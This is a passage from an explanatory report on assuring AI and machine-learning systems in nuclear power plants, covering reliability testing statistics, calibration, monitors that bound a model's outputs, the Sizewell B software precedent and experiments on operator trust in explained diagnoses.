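The licensee should set the pass marks before running the tests. Otherwise, because there are several explanation methods and several ways to score them, it could find a favourable combination for almost any model. People outside the development team should repeat at least some of the tests, as is already expected in Britain for conventional software.

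Good results on faithfulness tests would justify using the explanation to look for flaws in the model or to support a limited claim about which inputs the model uses. They would not show that the model's answers are correct. In an exercise run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, licensees and technologists similarly concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models.

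## Showing reliability when an explanation is not enough

A faithful explanation shows why a model gave an answer, but not how often its answers are wrong. Suppose a model at Salem classifies a waterbox as healthy because the temperature difference is low, and the explanation correctly shows that the model relied on that reading. If a thermometer is stuck, the waterbox may still be full of grass. To learn how often the model makes such mistakes, the licensee has to compare many of the model's answers with the actual condition of the waterboxes, which it can do without any explanation.

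A probabilistic risk assessment needs a failure probability for every component whose failure matters. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many similar valves. In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC knew of no method for estimating this probability for an AI component. They suggested that the licensee might have to rely on the architecture of the surrounding system instead.

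### Whether the failure probability is still missing

Adelard's doubts about matching the reliability of conventional software suggest that the position had changed little by March 2026. A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades risk by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily people or other equipment could detect it. It leaves out how often failures happen because that may be hard to determine. Its example is a failure on data unlike anything in the training set. The likelihood of such a failure could also change each time the developer retrains the model.

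The three regulators' statement is too strong if taken literally. A licensee can put an upper limit on a model's failure probability by testing it on cases drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in the plant. This works even though a fixed network normally gives the same answer to the same input, because the randomness comes from which inputs the plant produces. Nobody can list the inputs that cause errors, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random.

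The statement still holds in practice for most safety uses, because the licensee needs a great many tests and must show that they resemble real demands.

### How many tests a reliability claim needs

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a function to work, such as a loss of coolant that should trip the reactor. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen demand. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is:

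(1 − p)ⁿ

The licensee wants this probability to be small for any model that is not good enough. For 95 percent confidence, a model with failure probability p should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. Writing the confidence as C gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of one in 1,000, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. The table gives the results for other targets. The last column assumes that the tests are ten-minute simulations run one after another.

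| Failure probability to rule out | Tests without a failure, at 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |

Running several simulations at once would shorten this, but checking the answers can also take a long time. Adelard points out that in most applications a person has to decide what the right output is or review the model's output. At two minutes a case, checking 29,956 cases would take about 1,000 hours.

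If the model fails once, the licensee needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same claim of one in 1,000, and it has to plan for that possibility in advance. If it retrains the model to correct the failure, the count goes back to zero because the result is a new model, and the developer has now seen one of the test cases.

For a model that runs continuously, the licensee measures reliability over operating time instead of separate demands. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model makes a dangerous error no more than once in ten years on average, the licensee needs about 30 years of operation without such an error. The licensee could combine records from several similar plants, but would then have to show that the model faces the same conditions at each.

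### When the tests do not represent real demands

Passing thousands of tests proves little if they contain too few difficult cases. Suppose a diagnostic model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary demands but on one in ten demands where a sensor has also failed. If 5 percent of real demands involve a failed sensor, its true failure probability is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0051

This is about five times worse than a target of one in 1,000. But if only 0.1 percent of the test cases include a failed sensor, the model's average failure probability per test is just 0.0002, and it has a 55 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. With the right mixture of cases, it would almost certainly fail at least one.

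Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error, because it is in the tests themselves. Developers often split one data set into training and test parts, so both have the same gaps. Adelard notes that such a test shows the model fits the data, not that it will behave as intended in service.

Sometimes the licensee should include more faults in the training and test data than the plant would normally produce. For example, a leak-detection model needs enough leaks to learn from, and the test set needs enough to measure how many the model misses. The licensee then has to adjust the test results for how often leaks really occur. If a model detects 97 percent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy records, 98 percent of its alarms will be correct when half the test records contain leaks. If one record in 1,000 contains a leak in service, fewer than 5 percent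 of its alarms will be correct.

The tests also have to be independent. Simulating one pipe break for ten minutes and recording it every second produces 600 records, but they are closer to one test than to 600. The Salem researchers had more than 220,000 records from only six groups of pumps, so the size of the data set is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a seventh group.

### Reducing the number of tests

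A licensee may have other reasons to trust the model, such as a good development process or an interpretable structure. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) lists conservative Bayesian inference among the approaches to strengthening reliability claims. Engineers using this method combine their earlier belief with test results, making the most pessimistic assumptions that belief allows.

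Suppose an engineer has confidence θ, before testing, that the failure probability is no more than ε. The pessimistic assumption is that the probability is exactly ε if she is right, and only just above the target p if she is wrong, which makes a bad model as hard as possible to expose. After n tests without a failure, her confidence that the model meets the target is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

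If the target is one in 1,000 and she starts 90 percent confident that the model is ten times better, she needs 830 tests to reach 95 percent confidence in the target. She needs 2,329 if she starts at 70 percent, and 3,270 if she starts at 50 percent. The last figure is higher than the simple formula requires because the two methods define confidence differently and this one uses worst-case assumptions.

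An explanation might justify some of the initial confidence. A short rule list that an assessor has checked against the physics could reasonably support a higher θ than a black box could. But there is no accepted way to turn good explanations into a figure such as 90 percent. A licensee that chose 90 percent because the heat maps looked sensible would be relying on an opinion in place of more than 2,000 tests.

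### The Sizewell B precedent

Britain had a similar dispute over conventional software in the early 1990s. Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor in Suffolk that began generating in 1995, relies on software for its primary protection system, and the original program had about 100,000 lines of code. The licensee, Nuclear Electric, first aimed to show that the system would fail on no more than about one demand in 10,000. Specialists in software reliability doubted that any practical amount of testing and analysis could support that claim.

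There was plenty of evidence that the software was good. Independent analysts examined the code with mathematical tools, and testers ran the finished system through simulated accidents. It was difficult, however, to convert this evidence into a probability of failure. Analysis can show that code matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong, and there was no agreed way to calculate how much a careful development process lowers the chance of failure.

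The final safety case claimed one failure in 1,000 demands. The plant also had a secondary protection system that used magnetic logic circuits instead of software, so safety didn't depend on the program alone. If two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in a million.

However, different designs do not guarantee independent failures. Suppose 10 percent of demands are difficult, both systems fail on one in 100 of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each system still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but the probability that both fail is:

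0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

This is ten times the figure that simple multiplication gives. A neural network and a conventional program could have the same problem if, for example, both depend on a sensor that gives poor readings in certain accidents.

Sizewell B shows that a regulator can accept a complex system without proof that it is free of faults, provided the licensee claims only modest reliability for it and backs it up with a different system. It doesn't follow that a licensee could make the same claim of one failure in 1,000 for a neural network. The assessors at Sizewell B could read the code and compare it with a written specification, but assessors would have much less to examine in a neural network.

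### What a confidence score means

Many models report a confidence score with each answer, but the score matches the probability that the answer is correct only if the model is well calibrated. In one case at Salem, the random forest predicted fouling with 82 percent confidence. To check whether about 82 out of 100 such predictions are correct, engineers would have to collect predictions with scores near 82 percent and count how many were right.

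Adelard describes several ways to produce a confidence score for a model's answer. Developers can train the model to output a score alongside its answer, calculate one from the strength of the output signal, or check whether the answer stays the same on similar inputs. Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance of the answer being right.

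Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. Large differences are a useful warning, but similar outputs are less informative because all the networks were trained on the same data. If those data contain no examples of a certain fault, every network may classify the faulty equipment as healthy with high confidence.

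When a model predicts a quantity, conformal prediction can give an error range with a mathematical guarantee, without anyone having to understand the model. For the model that predicts moisture carryover in boiling-water reactors, engineers could compare its predictions with 99 measurements that the developers hadn't used in training, then sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.02 percentage points, they report each new prediction plus or minus 0.02 points. On average, at least 95 percent of new measurements will fall within these ranges.

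The guarantee only applies if the new cases come from the same population as the 99, so a change of fuel design could invalidate it. It is also an average. If a tenth of cases are unusual, the ranges could be right 99 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 59 percent of the time in unusual ones, and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. The engineer probably needs the prediction most in the unusual cases, but small nuclear data sets make it hard to check those separately.

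### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An obvious precaution is to stop using the model when its inputs differ from its training data. The simplest check is a range for each sensor, but this misses strange combinations. Suppose a pump's motor current and bearing temperature normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If a and b are their distances from their averages in standard deviations, a common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance d, comes from:

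d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

When both readings are two standard deviations above average, d is 2.1, which is unremarkable. When the current is two standard deviations above average and the temperature is two below, d is 8.9. A range check would treat the two cases alike, because each reading is equally far from its average in both.

Other detectors learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when a record doesn't fit. The system at Purdue University's PUR-1 reactor used a related idea to detect falsified data, but its success is not evidence that a detector would recognise an unfamiliar accident.

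False alarms also limit how sensitive a detector can be. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of hourly records, staff will get about 88 false alarms a year from one model. If they make it less sensitive, it will miss more of the unfamiliar cases. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error, because a model may handle a strange input correctly and fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

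Adelard advises licensees not to rely heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A detector that learns from the training data has many of the same weaknesses as the model it monitors, and some detection methods reduce the model's accuracy. Adelard recommends that the hazard analysis examine what would happen if the detector missed an unfamiliar input.

A licensee can sometimes make the conditions a model needs easier to check instead. If a camera-based model works only in good light, writing a rule that recognises every badly lit image is difficult. The plant could install more lamps and a light meter, and switch the model off when the meter reads too low. To confirm that the lighting is adequate, the regulator could then assess a conventional instrument rather than the network.

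### From the simulator to the plant

Reactors rarely have accidents, so developers usually train diagnostic models on simulated ones. The Korean researchers who compared explanation methods, for example, showed that their networks could tell simulated scenarios apart, but not how the networks would perform on readings from a real reactor.

Even a detailed simulator simplifies the plant. Real sensors drift, respond late and pick up electrical noise, and operators don't all act at the same moment. A network may also learn a feature that exists only in the simulation, such as a pressure curve that is perfectly smooth until a pipe breaks. Small changes in the data can affect a trained model unpredictably, so Adelard expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulations. Adelard sees a better case for using simulated data to fill gaps in other data.

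Noise was also a concern in a 2023 British exercise where regulators and companies discussed possible uses of AI. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), participants found that data with a different level of noise could make a system's output worse. They thought combining several data streams might help, because a small change in one would then have less effect.

A licensee can measure part of the gap between simulator and plant. It can run the model on years of normal plant records and count the false alarms. It can also simulate past reactor trips and compare the model's answers on the simulations with its answers on the recordings. Training the model on one simulation program and testing it on another would expose features peculiar to the first. Experiments on real equipment, like Argonne's on its sodium loop, also help measure the gap.

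None of these tests covers a severe accident in the actual plant. If the model's role depends on its performance in such an accident, the licensee has to rely partly on an argument that the simulator is accurate enough. That argument must cover the details the network uses as well as those that matter to a human engineer. A faithful explanation can help by showing which details the network uses.

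### Testing inspection models blind

Ultrasonic inspection is easier to test, because a laboratory can make cracked welds. American rules already require inspectors to prove their skill on specimens without knowing where the flaws are. Examiners record how many flaws an inspector finds, how many false calls she makes and how accurately she measures the flaws. European practice combines such trials with a written technical justification of why the inspection method should also find flaws that the specimens don't contain.

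Examiners can give the same blind test to a program that interprets ultrasonic data. The test requires a manageable number of flaws because the targets are modest. To show with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 90 percent of a certain kind of flaw, the program must find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it misses one.

Shorter tests can pass unreliable programs. If a test contains ten flaws and the pass mark is eight, a program that detects only 70 percent of such flaws would still pass 38 percent of the time. A developer who could try several versions would probably find one that passed, so the examiners should limit the number of attempts and use new specimens each time.

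An average can also hide poor performance on the flaws that matter. A program might find every deep crack but only half the shallow ones, or do well on one type of weld and badly on another. The licensee should therefore set separate targets for each flaw size and location, as well as a limit on false calls.

The main obstacle is that nuclear components have few defects, because they are made to a high standard. ONR advises licensees to decide early whether they can use data from other applications or synthetic data. Developers can copy the echo from a real crack into many images of welds without defects. These images are useful for training, but 1,000 images made from 20 cracks are not 1,000 independent tests. The blind test should use cracks that were not used to make the training images.

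ONR also notes that a model with a single task is easier to validate than a general-purpose one. When a model marks a possible defect on a radiograph, an inspector can look at the same place and judge for herself. Checking the marked places is less useful for finding defects the model did not mark, so the blind test has to measure how many it misses.

The technical justification is harder to write for a neural network than for a conventional procedure. Physics can show that a crack of a certain depth should produce a detectable echo, but not that the network will recognise it. Evidence that the network responds to the echo rather than the shape of the weld would strengthen the justification. This is one of the few places where an explanation could directly support a claim about untested cases, though the blind results should count for more.

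### Whether a model can qualify like a person

Regulators license operators and accept qualified inspectors without knowing how their brains produce decisions. These people study, pass examinations, work under supervision and take further tests. One can reasonably ask why a model that does better in the same tests should also have to be explainable. ONR's 2021 report has a section on this view of machines as people, and compares the human-factors parts of ONR's safety principles with machine-learning systems.

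The argument is persuasive up to a point. It shows that a complete account of how a decision is made can't be a general requirement for nuclear safety, and that blind testing is useful evidence when nobody can inspect the decision process. If a licensee has shown in a fair test that a model finds more cracks than qualified inspectors do, it would be odd to ignore the result just because people can describe their reasoning.

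But the examinations rely on extensive knowledge about people. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that human capabilities and vulnerabilities have been well established over decades. An inspector who recognises a crack in one image will almost certainly recognise it after a tiny change in brightness, so examiners don't test that. A neural network might miss the crack after the same change. An examiner can also ask an operator what she would do if a gauge failed, and her answer is some evidence of how she would handle many situations outside the test.

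Qualified people also make different mistakes from one another, at least sometimes, whereas every copy of a network has the same blind spots, so a second copy cannot serve as an independent check.

Engineers expect operators to make errors, so they give them procedures and second checks, and install automatic systems that trip the reactor if an operator fails to act. A model that qualifies the way an operator does should have the same protections around it. This route is therefore less attractive to a licensee, because it can't justify removing those protections.

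### Limiting what a wrong output can do

If a licensee can't show that a model is reliable enough, it can design the plant so that a wrong output is harmless. For example, if a neural network adjusts a feedwater valve to improve efficiency, conventional software could keep the valve between 45 and 55 percent open and limit its movement to 1 percent a minute. Engineers would then need to analyse only the positions and speeds that the software permits.

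The analysis has to include combinations of settings, because a safe value for one setting may be unsafe with a certain value of another. If the network controls five settings with ten permitted values each, there are 100,000 combinations. The order of the commands matters too. Adelard warns that a network's sensitivity to noise can make its output oscillate even when the input is nearly constant. A valve that moves back and forth for months could wear out even if it stays within its limits.

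A safe range also doesn't justify using the network. Adelard observes that a random number generator could operate safely behind the same limits. To meet the ALARP standard, the British licensee would still have to show that the network is preferable to a conventional controller.

If the model's permitted outputs can't be limited to safe ones, an independent monitor has to intervene. One kind checks that the plant is in conditions for which the licensee has approved the model. Another checks the model's commands or their effects, such as the water level in a steam generator. A third checks the model's internal state, but this depends on the component it is supposed to check. The first two can be conventional systems with their own sensors, which makes it much easier to argue that they are independent.

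If the monitor's limits are too wide, it may act too late to prevent harm, but limits that are too narrow will make it keep disconnecting a model that is working well, and the plant will lose the benefit of using it. The monitor also needs a safe fallback to hand control to. For the feedwater valve, this could be the old controller. For a task that only AI can do, it is usually a person, who must have enough time to take over.

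Monitors work best when a wrong output is easy to recognise. Adelard's *Route Map* rates a model whose failures could have a minor effect on a safety function as low risk if conventional monitors or people can easily detect those failures, and as medium risk if they can't. For functions with a significant effect on safety, the ratings are medium and high. A mistaken command to open a valve fully is easy to detect, but a plausible wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed until other equipment starts to fail.

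In design work, a conventional program can check a model's answer before anyone uses it. A model might propose thousands of ways to arrange fuel in a reactor core, and an established physics code can calculate whether each one meets the safety limits. The model can still be useful if 99 out of 100 proposals fail, because engineers discard those. They should still keep a margin from the limits, since a search through that many arrangements may find one that passes only because of an error in the physics code.

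The last defence is a conventional layer that keeps the plant safe whatever the model does. Its value depends on how often the model challenges it, which is the number the licensee doesn't have. The licensee can get round this by having the monitor disconnect the model after one bad command and allowing staff to reconnect it no more than once a month. There can then be at most 12 challenges a year, however unreliable the model is. If the monitor fails on one challenge in 1,000 and the reactor trip on one in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail with a frequency of no more than:

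12 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Not every such event would damage the core, but the figure is close to the boundary between a very small and a small increase in risk under the NRC's guidance. If staff could reconnect the model every day, the figure would be about 30 times higher. The calculation also assumes that a working monitor detects every bad command, and that the monitor shares no sensors, power supply or software with the trip system. Engineers know how to investigate these assumptions because they concern conventional equipment.

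In April 2026, ONR summarised the research on such systems. Researchers had not found suitable ways to assure safety and security where a failure of the AI would have significant consequences, and they had found significant challenges where workers interact with the AI. But they concluded that licensees could successfully deploy AI in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combined it with other technologies. This part of the summary describes Adelard's research, so it does not independently support Adelard's conclusions.

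ONR itself added that it was seeing signs that suitable architectures might let licensees demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. The summary doesn't specify which applications, and the document is not a formal regulatory position. The observation is somewhat encouraging for a licensee that wants a network to adjust a feedwater valve within fixed limits, but there is still no accepted way to show that a network could safely decide when to trip the reactor without a conventional system as backup.

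## Giving operators explanations they can use

Conventional monitors may miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an AI, which leaves the operator to catch it. Adelard suggests that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who watch for signs of failure in the AI as well as in the plant.

### What an operator needs during an abnormal event

An abnormal event is a disturbance, such as a failed pump or a leaking valve, that could trip the reactor if nobody deals with it. Alarms alert the crew, who must diagnose the fault and choose the right abnormal operating procedure, a written set of steps for that fault. A large plant has many of these procedures, and different faults can begin with similar symptoms. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) ranks diagnosis among the crew's hardest and most critical tasks.

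Operators may have only minutes to use an explanation. If the water level in a steam generator is at 50 percent and falling by 5 percentage points a minute, and the reactor trips at 25 percent, the crew has five minutes before the trip. An operator who spends two of them studying a chart of 20 inputs has three left to choose a procedure and act on it. Operators usually have more time after a trip, because automatic systems act first. British designers aim for a plant that needs no human action for about 30 minutes after a serious fault.

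Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a screen around the judgements an operator makes before she starts a procedure. Its main contents are:

| What the operator has to judge | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What might be wrong | Several possible faults, each with a confidence level |
| Why the model suggests a fault | The plant systems and readings that contributed most |
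| Whether the procedure applies | Each of its entry conditions, marked true or false |
| Whether to believe the instruments | Any reading that a separate check has found faulty |
| How long is left | The time until a trip, and the readings closest to their limits |

Only the second row explains the model. The others mostly help the operator check the diagnosis or decide how urgent it is. If the model reports a leak and one of the procedure's entry conditions is false, the operator has a reason to hesitate, regardless of what the model based its diagnosis on. Shin and Lee also argue in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* that operators need enough additional information to reach their own judgement when the model is wrong.

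The screen shows the leading diagnosis first and reveals the alternatives, readings and trend graphs when the operator selects them. A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most in red, orange or yellow. This is quicker to read than a list of numbers, but the colours could be confusing because the screen also colours the time until a trip according to risk. An operator in a hurry might mistake a red pump for one in danger. Cho and Lee plan to connect the screen to a simulator and test it with operators, which would show whether this happens.

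### Trusting a model too much or too little

An operator who relies on a model more than its performance justifies (over-trust) accepts its mistakes, and one who relies on it less (under-trust) rejects good advice. Human oversight is only useful if the operator can tell the model's mistakes from its good advice.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses and 950 are right. If the operator accepts them all, the plant acts on 950 correct diagnoses and her oversight adds nothing. If she ignores the model, she does only as well as she would alone. If she corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but overrules 10 correct diagnoses, the total rises to 970. If she corrects the same 30 but overrules 50 correct diagnoses, the total falls to 930, which is worse than if she had accepted them all.

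People can over-trust equipment much simpler than a machine-learning model. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A panel light suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The crew took more than two hours to stop the leak. A clear explanation of what the light showed would have given them a reason to look for other evidence of whether the valve had shut.

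*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of the person using it. A display can increase trust without making the model more trustworthy, so a survey showing that operators trust a model more is not enough to show that they use it better.

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust* (2025) proposes a way to compare trust with trustworthiness when people use language models in nuclear plants. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing she is to say yes. The usual measure of the first is:

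d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H could be the share of correct outputs that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs she accepts. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The table applies the formula to two imaginary explanation displays.

| Display | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
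| Explanation A | 95% | 71% | 1.1 |
| Explanation B | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

Operators accept the most advice with explanation A, and would probably report the most trust in it. But they are no better at recognising mistaken advice than they were with no explanation, and they accept far more of it, so a licensee should prefer explanation B.

### Accident-diagnosis models not yet tested on operators

Much of the nuclear research on explanations for operators stops before any operator has used them. In *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, Najar and Wang (2024) aim to help operators respond to a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. They trained neural networks to classify the break as small, medium or large and to predict the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding.

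The data came from PCTRAN, a reactor simulator that runs on a personal computer. Each of the 44,639 records had ten readings, such as reactor power, coolant pressure and steam-generator pressure. Najar and Wang used 70 percent of the records for training, 20 percent for testing and the rest for validation. They compared an integrated model, which first classified the break and then used the result to help predict the temperature, with a combined model, which did both at once.

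On the test records, the integrated model classified 96.96 percent of breaks correctly, with an average temperature error of 5.51 °C. The combined model classified 93.90 percent correctly, with an average temperature error of 8.22 °C. Both had trouble separating medium breaks from large ones. Najar and Wang preferred the combined model because it was simpler and took less computing time. This is a questionable choice for use in an accident, since the combined model made about twice as many classification errors.

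They then used SHAP to rank the readings. Steam-generator pressure came first for both the break size and the temperature. They considered this physically sensible, because losing coolant leaves the steam generators less able to remove heat and their pressure rises. But steam-generator pressure can also rise after an ordinary turbine trip with no leak. An operator who saw it ranked first would still need other evidence that a pipe had broken. The model couldn't provide that evidence, because its only possible answers were three sizes of break.

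Najar and Wang conclude that the model's performance and transparency establish operators' trust in it, but they did not test this, since no operators took part. The accuracy figures also come from simulated records, many of which may be successive moments of the same few accidents.

Najar and Wang's later paper, *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents* (2026), uses concentrations of radioactive substances to classify accidents. Of the models they tried, a random forest had strong accuracy and a shorter computing time. They also explained why it misclassified some accidents and checked those reasons against engineering principles. The abstract doesn't mention a trial with operators.

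Explaining known mistakes can help a developer improve the training data. An operator has a harder problem because she doesn't know during an accident whether the model's diagnosis is wrong. To help her, explanations of wrong diagnoses would have to look different from explanations of right ones.

### What experiments with people have found

Evidence from licensed nuclear operators is scarce, so most of the useful comparisons come from students and other industries. In an experiment published in 2012, graduate students acted as nuclear operators and used a rule-based tool that matched alarms to abnormal operating procedures. With the tool, they decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental workload. The result supports helping crews choose a procedure, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of explaining it.

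*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations from those of accuracy. The researchers divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, measured diagnosis time and surveyed participants on trust, workload, confidence and situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

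People performed better with explanations and reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust. This is worrying for a nuclear plant because it suggests that explanations could raise trust in a poor model as well as a good one, but the evidence is weak. With only about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. The comparison between sessions with and without explanations is stronger because each person did both.

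More detailed explanations may help most when a case is ambiguous. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft anomalies with an AI assistant. They did much worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but the most advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. An ambiguous reactor event may leave little time to read a long explanation, so this benefit might not carry over to a control room unless the crew can understand the details quickly.

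In an experiment on maintenance decisions, however, telling people about the reasoning behind a machine-learning aid had no significant effect on their trust, workload, self-confidence or reliance on the aid.

An experiment on a simulated chemical plant tested a decision-support system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. Of the 48 volunteers, mostly students, 25 had the system. It was partly interpretable because its main component was a network of probabilities based largely on physical equations. In two of the three scenarios, people with the system reacted and responded significantly faster than those without it. In the third, more complex scenario, there was no significant difference. People with the system were less frustrated, but their overall workload was about the same.

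The researchers measured situation awareness by asking volunteers questions about the plant during the scenarios and by having them rate their own awareness after each one. The group with decision support did worse on the questions, but the groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly. People may therefore lose track of a plant without noticing. Dutta and colleagues measured situation awareness with surveys, which is a reason to be cautious about the improvement they found.

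These experiments don't show how much explanations would help a licensed crew. Students have less experience, so they may gain more from advice and be slower to notice when it is wrong. In a crew, a supervisor may also question a diagnosis that one operator has accepted.

A better nuclear experiment would have licensed crews diagnose the same simulated events without a model, with a model that doesn't explain its diagnoses, and with one that does. Some of the model's diagnoses would have to be wrong. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 40 to 20 percent in the share of wrong diagnoses that crews accept, researchers would need roughly 80 wrong diagnoses in each of the two conditions with a model. If each crew saw four, this would take about 20 crews. A reactor typically has only five or six, so the researchers would probably need crews from several plants.

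### "Trust but verify" and its display

INL's researchers based their approach to trust on their observation that nuclear staff do not rely on a single source of data to make a decision. In an early trial of the fouling display for Salem, people used the model as one more source of evidence and were more likely to trust it once they could check its answer against other information. Walker and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and argue that staff will probably reject a model that forces them to make decisions differently.

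The full display is for staff at a monitoring and diagnostic centre, who have more time than control-room operators. Its main page has seven areas:

- menus for choosing the model and the readings to examine
- the current plant readings
- the diagnosis, the model's confidence and a warning if the data are unfamiliar
- a graph of one reading, with a forecast for the next 24 hours
- controls for plotting several readings together
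- either that comparison or an explanation from LIME or SHAP
- the current reading's place in the range of past data

A member of the monitoring staff asked for the comparison of readings to appear by default, so users have to select the explanation to see it. This choice makes sense because the explanation can be less informative than the readings. In one example, LIME attributed a fouling diagnosis mainly to a temperature difference above 14.59 °F, which an engineer can compare with past values. It also listed a motor current between 46.52 and 258.61 amps, a range so wide that an engineer can learn little about the pump from it.

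The warning about unfamiliar data addresses a problem the team found in a separate test, where the models' stated confidence would have badly misled a user relying on it alone. They trained several models to predict a motor's temperature, using only records in which the cooling water warmed by less than 15 °F, then tested them on 972 records outside that limit. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true temperature 95 percent of the time. For a random forest, it did so for 43 percent of the test records closest to the training data and only 4 percent of those farthest away. For another model, the figures were 18 percent and zero.

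Most of the display's information comes from the same sensors, so if the outlet thermometer sticks, the diagnosis, explanation, graph and forecast may all be wrong in the same way. Looking at all four would feel like verification but wouldn't check much. Staff at Salem can also measure the inlet pressure by hand, and that reading is better evidence because the model doesn't use it.

Of the 32 people surveyed about the display, 27 agreed that it gave them enough information to trust the recommendation. Only seven would trust the model if it contradicted their own conclusion, while nine would not and 16 were neutral. This caution is probably healthy, but the respondents were conference attendees, and most were probably not the staff who would use the display.

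Walker and colleagues proposed a more demanding study in which people decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. It would record their speed, accuracy and confidence, with confidence as the main measure. That is a poor choice because trusting the model too much also makes people confident. Accuracy would be more informative, especially if the model were sometimes wrong. Another weakness is that the study would test the effect of the recommendation rather than the effect of explaining it.

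In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned the display into software called VIPER and worked on it with PSEG staff and other nuclear experts. They arranged the information in layers and added language models that answer questions about a diagnosis. They also let several diagnostic models vote. A unanimous vote could encourage over-trust if users don't realise that the models can make the same mistakes.

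### When almost every alarm is false

As with the leak-detection model, an accurate model's alarms can be mostly false when real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour and the pump develops two real faults a year, each present at one check. The model detects 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy checks. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected numbers are:

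real alarms = 2 × 0.99 = 1.98

false alarms = 8,758 × 0.01 = 87.58

Only 1.98 of the 89.56 alarms, or about 2 percent, are real. With 100 such models, a plant's staff would get about 24 false alarms a day. They would soon learn that most alarms are false, and might then ignore a real one.

An explanation of the model's reasoning may not help much. The model raises a false alarm because healthy readings happen to resemble a fault, so the explanation will often name the same readings as it would for a real one. "High bearing temperature" could describe both a failing bearing and a faulty thermometer. To separate them, the staff need information that differs between real and false alarms. The amount it has to differ comes from Bayes' rule:

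odds after a check = odds before × (share of real alarms that pass / share of false alarms that pass)

When an alarm sounds, the odds that it is real are about 1 to 44. To make the odds even, a check must be about 44 times as likely to pass a real alarm as a false one. A check that passes 90 percent of real alarms and 2 percent of false ones would do this, and would leave staff between three and four alarms a year to investigate.

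That check would also reject one real alarm in ten. If staff ignored every alarm it rejected, they would miss a fault about once every five years, compared with once every 50 years if they investigated them all. That might be unacceptable for an emergency pump. The plant could instead use the check to decide which alarms to investigate first, and have someone look at the rest by the end of the shift.

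Good checks use evidence that the model didn't. Operators can read a second thermometer to see whether the bearing is really hot, use a physical equation to test whether the readings are consistent with each other, and look in the work log to see whether someone has just started the pump. Waiting an hour for a second alarm also takes little effort. If false alarms occurred independently, two in a row would happen less than once a year. But a stuck thermometer would keep causing them, and a real fault might need action within the hour.

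Shin and colleagues' method of flagging diagnoses with unusual explanations could be another check. A licensee could test it by running it on recorded false alarms and simulated faults and counting how many of each it flags. The method won't separate real alarms from false ones if their explanations look alike, even when those explanations are faithful.

### Training, lost skills and taking back control

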